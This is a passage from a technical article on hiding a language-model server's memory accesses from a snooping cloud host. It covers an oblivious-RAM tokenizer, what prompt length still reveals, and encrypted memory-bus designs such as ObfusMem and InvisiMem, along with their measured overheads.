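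OTRO also uses a larger stash than the standard design. For Llama 3.1, the stash holds 16,000 entries instead of 639, so each copy lasts 25 times as long. Scanning the stash takes only about 2 microseconds because the processor can compare many entries at once.

The remaining delay disappears behind the graphics processor's work. OTRO splits a long prompt into chunks, and while the graphics processor works on one chunk, the main processor tokenizes the next and rearranges used copies. Without this overlap, a prompt of 100,000 words would need

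100,000 × 17.7 lookups / 16,000 ≈ 111 copies

to avoid waiting. With it, 29 are enough, as long as the main processor can rearrange copies at least as fast as the tokenizer uses them up. At full speed, the graphics processor handles 25,000 tokens per second, for which the tokenizer needs 15.5 lookups each. That uses up

25,000 × 15.5 / 16,000 ≈ 24 copies per second,

and the test machine could rearrange 28. The table compares the four models.

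| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Copies used up per second | 24.2 | 24.8 | 16.6 | 48.1 |
| Copies rearranged per second | 28.0 | 30.8 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Copies kept | 29 | 26 | 40 | 40 |
| Extra memory for the tokenizer | 1.6 GB | 1.2 GB | 2.4 GB | 2.4 GB |
| Wait for first token, 100,000 words, unprotected | 15.8 s | 18.5 s | 11.1 s | 4.4 s |
| Change with OTRO | −2.4% | −2.4% | −4.1% | +40% to +90% beyond 16,000 words |

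Gemma 3 4B is too fast for the method because the graphics processor finishes each chunk before the main processor can catch up. By the same figures, Gemma 3 12B also misses the requirement slightly, although Lee and colleagues count it among the models that meet it. Forty copies are enough for one long prompt, but a steady stream of long prompts could use them up.

OTRO appeared faster than an unprotected tokenizer only because it overlapped tokenization with the graphics processor's work. The unprotected system could have done the same, but in the comparison it tokenized the whole prompt before the graphics processor started. Tokenizing Llama's longest prompts takes about 4% of the wait, so a fair comparison would probably show OTRO up to 2% behind, which is still a small slowdown.

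Short prompts need less computation, so less of the delay that OTRO adds is masked by it. At 2,000 words, the shortest length tested, OTRO roughly doubled the wait to about 260 milliseconds, which few users would notice. Many chat messages are much shorter, and Lee and colleagues didn't measure how much OTRO would delay them.

Lee and colleagues also tested Llama under a continuous load of prompts with 4,000 to 16,000 words. OTRO answered at most 2% fewer requests per second at full load. At the lowest load with 4,000-word prompts, the slowest 1% of requests waited 2.3 seconds for the first token instead of 1.8. An oblivious map like the one Hornetz and colleagues used peaked at about 0.85 requests per second, compared with 4.4 for OTRO. A tree ORAM changes with every lookup, so it can handle only one at a time.

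The detokenizer is easier to protect because it looks up one token every few tens of milliseconds. A tree ORAM that used 50 to 68 MB of extra memory slowed the output by at most about 2%.

### What an attacker still learns

ORAM doesn't hide how many lookups a program makes. With Llama's tokenizer, the number is close to 3.2 for every byte of the prompt, plus 11, but it also varies a little with the content. To measure what this gives away, Lee and colleagues imagined an attacker who knows that a prompt is one of 20,000 from a public collection. Identifying it takes

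log<sub>2</sub> 20,000 ≈ 14.3 bits.

A prompt's length in bytes reveals 8.75 bits of information about it, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among 46 equally likely prompts. Knowing the exact number of lookups as well reduces the 46 to about three. OTRO therefore adds dummy lookups until the total is a multiple of 1,600, so that the total reveals almost nothing beyond what the length does. The dummy lookups take up to 92 milliseconds per prompt, though much of that time can overlap with other work.

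The prompt's length remains visible. For prompts of more than 500 bytes, the length narrowed a list of candidate prompts to about two on average. This is close to a worst case, because a real attacker rarely has a list that includes the user's prompt. But the leak matters if the host wants to check whether somebody has submitted a known document. The service can pad prompts to a few standard lengths, which is a separate measure from ORAM.

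A bigger concern is that OTRO protects only the tokenizer's tables. The program joins the fragments of each word in a small working area, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that its accesses there can reveal the word's length and number of tokens. They argue that the attacker already knows this from the length of the prompt, but the total length doesn't show how the prompt divides into words. A host that knows a sentence has words of 2, 6, 10 and 7 letters still has to guess the words, but it has much more information to guess from. OTRO also compares names with a branch that depends on the data. A host that counts instructions might be able to exploit this, though developers could replace the branch with an equivalent instruction that doesn't branch.

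Even with oblivious memory accesses, an interposer can see repeated ciphertext if the encryption is deterministic. Lee and colleagues point out that OTRO moves its entries to new addresses at each rearrangement, where the same data has different ciphertext, so an attacker can't recognise an entry afterwards. This protects the table before and after a rearrangement but not during it. A bitonic sort is a long series of conditional swaps, and an attacker can tell from the ciphertext whether each one took place, as in the cryptographic code that *Cipherfix* describes. An attacker who saw enough of these writes on the bus could follow the entries to their new addresses and undo the protection, though many of the writes would stay in the processor's caches. Lee and colleagues didn't test OTRO against a bus tap. They refer to Obelix and MC-ORAM, which also disguise repeated ciphertext, as complementary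 work.

### Which other parts of a model need it

A model's dense layers already access memory in a fixed pattern, so only the embedding table needs this protection, and only if the main processor runs the model. Researchers have proposed ORAM for this table, but reading every row on each lookup may be good enough. In the version of Llama 2 with about 6.7 billion weights, the table has 32,000 rows of 8,192 bytes, so a full scan reads 262 MB. Generating a token already requires reading about 13.4 GB of weights, at 2 bytes each, so the scan would add only about 2%.

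ORAM is much less useful for servers that skip inactive neurons. Take a layer of 16,384 neurons, with the weights of each neuron as one block. A path in the tree has 15 buckets, so fetching one neuron means reading

15 × 4 = 60 blocks.

Skipping inactive neurons would reduce the amount of data read only if fewer than 1 in 60 (about 1.7%) were active. In the models that Jo and colleagues examined, the average neuron was active for 1.5% to 26% of tokens. Even the sparsest of these models would gain nothing, because the program must also write the ORAM paths back and hide the number of active neurons. The developer may as well read the whole layer, which is oblivious without ORAM.

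Using ORAM to hide which experts a mixture-of-experts model chooses would also read more data than reading every expert. DeepSeek-V2 Lite uses 6 of 64 experts per layer for each token. An ORAM tree for 64 experts has paths of seven buckets, or 28 blocks, so six lookups would read the equivalent of 168 experts. ORAM is practical for a tokenizer because the entries are tiny and the lookups take far less time than the model's own work. Skipping neurons or experts reduces the model's own work, and hiding which ones the program skipped means losing that reduction.

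## Defences that encrypt or disguise the address bus

ORAM is slow because ordinary memory modules can't decrypt addresses, so a program has to hide each access it needs among others it doesn't. If the module could decrypt them, the processor could encrypt every address before sending it, and someone with an interposer couldn't tell which location was requested or whether the request was a read or a write. ObfusMem and InvisiMem, two designs from 2017, work this way, but both need a new kind of memory. An earlier design, HIDE, used ordinary memory but offered weaker protection.

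### Shuffling addresses within chunks

In *HIDE* (2004), Zhuang, Zhang and Pande examined XOM, an early type of secure processor meant to stop people from copying or tampering with programs. They described two attacks through the address bus and found that an attacker might crack 70% of a program's code.

One defence divides memory into chunks. The processor shuffles the blocks within a chunk into a secret order, and reshuffles them before any block's address appears on the bus a second time. Without the reshuffle, the attacker would see the same location read whenever the program needed the same data, and could count the repetitions. A square-root ORAM uses the same principle but shuffles the whole table, which takes far more work.

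The attacker can still see which chunk the program uses. Take the earlier table of 128,000 entries of 64 bytes each, and suppose a chunk holds 64 KB. The table fills

8,192,000 / 65,536 = 125 chunks,

with 1,024 entries in each. Every visible lookup therefore reveals about 7 of the 17 bits that identify an entry. An entry never moves to another chunk, so "doctor" leads to the same chunk throughout a conversation. An attacker could probably use a language model to choose among the 1,024 candidates, much as Jo and colleagues did with patterns of active neurons.

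*MemCloak* (2018), a later proposal for ordinary memory, describes this as a general problem. Most methods use a lot of bandwidth because they hide real accesses among many dummy ones, while methods with less overhead give up some security, for example by covering only a limited range of memory.

### Sharing a key with the memory

ObfusMem and InvisiMem both use stacked memory, in which layers of DRAM sit on a layer of logic circuits. *Trusted computing system with enhanced memory*, a patent on the InvisiMem design, argues that it is almost impossible to probe the vertical connections between the layers without destroying the package. The logic layer can therefore hold keys and decrypt addresses, and the attacker can reach only the bus between the stack and the processor.

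*ObfusMem* (Awad, Wang and colleagues, 2017) proposes a design in which manufacturers build a public and a private key into each processor and memory stack. When the computer starts, the processor and the memory use these keys to agree on session keys, which last until the next restart.

Before that, the processor and the memory each need the other's genuine public key. Otherwise, an attacker could insert a device between them that poses as each to the other and decrypts everything they exchange. Awad and colleagues' design allows three solutions: trust the company that assembled the computer, verify the parts through attestation, or generate the keys at start-up. Trusting the assembler makes little sense if it is the cloud company the customer wants to keep out.

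InvisiMem, by Aga and Narayanasamy (2017), in *InvisiMem*, has a simpler key setup. The processor uses the memory's public key to send it a set of secret keys and the starting values of several counters. To send the *i*-th request, the processor calculates

*C<sub>i</sub>* = (*a<sub>i</sub>*, *o<sub>i</sub>*) ⊕ AES<sub>*K*</sub>(*n<sub>i</sub>*),

where *a<sub>i</sub>* is the address, *o<sub>i</sub>* is the operation (read or write), *K* is the address key and *n<sub>i</sub>* is the current counter value. The memory has the same key and counter, so it can calculate the same AES output and remove it. Both sides then add 1 to the counter.

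If a program reads entry 100 twice, the counter changes between the reads, so the two encrypted requests look unrelated. The counter must never repeat under the same key, because an attacker could then XOR the two encrypted requests to cancel out the AES output and learn how the addresses differ. The AES calculation doesn't involve the address, so both sides can do it in advance and need only a quick XOR when the request is ready.

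Each request also carries authentication tags that depend on the counters. If an attacker changes an encrypted address or replays an old request, the tags don't match, and the memory ignores the request and returns a dummy reply. An interposer that redirects addresses, as in Battering RAM, would therefore fail.

The memory stores the data encrypted and encrypts it again with a new counter value each time it sends the data back, so two reads of the same block produce different signals on the bus. This would also stop the ciphertext dictionaries used in TEE.fail.

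### Hiding reads, writes and idle channels

Encrypting an address doesn't hide whether a request is a read or a write, because a write normally carries data to the memory and is therefore larger. ObfusMem hides the difference by pairing every read with a dummy write and every write with a dummy read. The dummies all use one fixed address, but the encryption makes it look different each time. After decryption, the memory could recognise that address and discard the request, which would explain how the design avoids extra writes to the DRAM.

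InvisiMem makes all requests the same size. Each request is 112 bytes, and a read request fills its 64-byte data field with encrypted random numbers. Every reply is 120 bytes, so the processor and the memory exchange 232 bytes to read 64.

On a computer with several memory channels, the address determines which channel a request uses. Someone watching all 16 channels of a large server could learn up to log<sub>2</sub> 16 = 4 bits of each address without decrypting anything. ObfusMem prevents this leak by sending dummy requests on every idle channel whenever another channel carries a real one.

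Unlike ObfusMem, InvisiMem can hide when requests occur. To do this, the processor and the memory both send packets at a constant rate, with dummy packets when there is nothing to send. The memory's rate must be constant too, because its response time can otherwise reveal whether two requests went to the same DRAM row.

A constant rate limits how fast a program can read memory. In the patent's simulations, one packet every 30 cycles gave the best balance of speed and energy. At 4 GHz, that would allow

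64 bytes × 4 billion / 30 ≈ 8.5 GB per second.

Reading a model's 13.4 GB of weights would alone take more than 1.5 seconds per token, so a server that runs the model on its main processor would need a much higher rate. According to the patent, the rate can differ between applications, but changing it while the program runs would bring little benefit and weaken the protection.

### Overheads in simulation

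Both teams simulated their systems for these tests instead of building them. The table shows their results beside the ORAM figures they used for comparison. Running times are relative to an unprotected system.

| Design | Average running time | Longest running time | Extra memory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ObfusMem | 1.11× | 1.32× | 0–2% |
| ORAM, in the ObfusMem comparison | 10.5× | not given | 100% |
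| InvisiMem, without constant rate | 1.11× | 1.53× | about 50% |
| InvisiMem, with constant rate | 1.14× | not given | about 50% |
| ORAM, as described in the InvisiMem patent | about 4× | not given | 100% |

The two ORAM figures differ by a factor of more than two, so the size of the advantage depends on which ORAM a designer compares with. The comparison also leaves out that ObfusMem and InvisiMem fail if the attacker gets inside the memory stack, while an ORAM works even if the attacker controls the memory completely.

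InvisiMem's extra memory holds the tags and counters that protect the integrity of the data. Hiding the addresses takes up no memory by itself. The patent gives a more favourable "memory utilization" of 91.66%, but this counts the tags and counters as useful contents. In the more compact of the patent's two layouts, one 64-byte block of tags and counters serves two 64-byte blocks of data, so a third of the memory isn't available to programs.

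The patent breaks down the running time for 22 standard benchmark programs on a simulated quad-core desktop processor with 4 GB of memory:

| Simulated system | Running time compared with ordinary, unprotected DRAM |
|---|---:|
| Stacked memory, no protection | 4.02% shorter |
| Data encryption added | 2.58% longer |
| Address encryption added | 5.55% longer |
| Integrity and protection against replay added | 10.81% longer |
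| Constant packet rate added | 14.21% longer |

Encrypting the addresses adds only about 3 percentage points to the slowdown. But stacked memory is faster than ordinary DRAM, which hides part of the slowdown from protection. The full design takes about 19% longer than the same stacked memory without protection.

Programs that use memory heavily tend to slow down more, so the slowdown for a language model on the main processor would probably be well above average. The full design also used 53% more energy than ordinary DRAM, and almost half of that increase came from the stacked memory itself, whose links consume power even when idle.

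### Why ordinary servers don't have it

Lee and colleagues noted in their 2020 Membuster paper that adding decryption to the memory could be expensive. The DDR standard is another obstacle because it has the processor control each bank's rows and columns directly. Stacked memory accepts packets, so it can more easily decrypt a request, check it and discard it if it is a dummy.

Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues (2023) object that encrypted channels of this type suit only packet-based memory, which has a very small market, and require fundamental changes to the memory system. Their proposal, SecDDR, works with directly attached DDR memory. However, it is designed to prevent replay, so it would help against Battering RAM but not against an attacker who records addresses.

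They also criticise earlier designs for assuming that the whole module is trustworthy. This is a bigger assumption for an ordinary module than for a stack, because a DDR module is a circuit board with many separate memory chips. If one chip decrypted the address and passed it to the others, an attacker could tap the wires between them. To avoid this, every chip would need its own key and decryption circuit, which would add cost to a part that manufacturers sell mainly on price.

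With encrypted addresses, customers would have to trust every company whose memory is in the server, as well as the companies they mainly trust for the hardware today, Intel, AMD or Nvidia. A memory maker that leaked its modules' private keys, or certified a fake module, could expose the traffic between processor and memory. Cloud companies routinely replace faulty modules, so the processor would have to verify each new one and reject any without a valid certificate.

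No DDR module on the market appears to decrypt addresses, and no published DDR standard appears to provide for it. The closest existing technology is probably CXL, a packet-based link for attaching extra memory to servers, because its specification includes optional encryption. But CXL memory usually supplements a server's DDR modules rather than replacing them, and a CXL device may also contain ordinary DRAM chips, whose wires would still carry unencrypted addresses.

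### Memory inside the processor package

Designers can also protect the bus by making it hard to reach. Lee and colleagues, who developed the OTRO tokenizer, trust the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside a graphics processor's package for this reason.

The assumption that attackers cannot tap the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside a graphics processor's package is reasonable, but it rests on the difficulty of the attack rather than on cryptography. An attacker would have to open the package without breaking the fine connections inside it. The machine would also have to keep working, because a user's prompt is in memory only while the server is processing it. Nobody appears to have published a successful tap of the HBM in a protected graphics processor.

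Past estimates of what an attacker can reach have proved too low, though. In 2002 Andrew Huang tapped a fast bus on the motherboard of Microsoft's Xbox and recovered its boot code and a decryption key. Tapping DDR memory also became far cheaper between Membuster and TEE.fail. Those buses ran through exposed wiring, so the same fall in cost won't necessarily happen with HBM. But the weights of a valuable model could justify an expensive laboratory attack, even if the attacker ruined several graphics processors while learning how to do it.

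HBM also protects only the data stored in it. In a typical confidential model server, the tokenizer, the detokenizer and the user's text remain in ordinary DRAM next to the main processor. Moving the tokenizer to the graphics processor would protect its tables, but Lee and colleagues found that this would make it far too slow. A small amount of memory inside the main processor's package would be a better place for the tables, because they are tiny by HBM standards.

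Some servers keep part of a model in ordinary DRAM because the graphics processor's memory is too small. If such a server copied a mixture-of-experts model's experts to the graphics processor only when they were needed, someone watching the DRAM bus could see which experts the model used. Each expert in DeepSeek-V2 Lite takes about 17 MB at 2 bytes per weight, so fetching one would produce a long, easily recognisable run of addresses.

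The token IDs and the results travel between the two processors over the encrypted PCIe link. Encryption hides the contents of a transfer, but not necessarily its size or timing. Each token ID normally takes up the same space whatever text it represents, so the size of a transfer could reveal how many tokens a prompt has, but not which tokens they are.

### A host that doesn't need the bus

Encrypting the bus has no effect on page faults, because the host learns the page number before any request reaches memory. Cache probes also work inside the processor, where addresses must be unencrypted for the cache to find the data. The attacks that recovered users' prompts from TDX guests would therefore work equally well against ObfusMem, InvisiMem or a main processor with its own HBM.

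Encrypting addresses as they leave the processor would probably not stop a host from following an enclave's accesses with the memory counters that Chen and colleagues used, because those counters are on the processor chip and the host could still read them.

Combining an encrypted bus with Autarky's changes to page management would block both interposers and page tracking without ORAM, but cache probes would still work. Oblivious tables already hide a tokenizer's lookups from all three attacks on existing hardware, so encrypted addresses would add little there. Encrypted addresses would be much more useful for software that hasn't been rewritten to be oblivious, provided the user trusts the host's software and worries only about someone with physical access.
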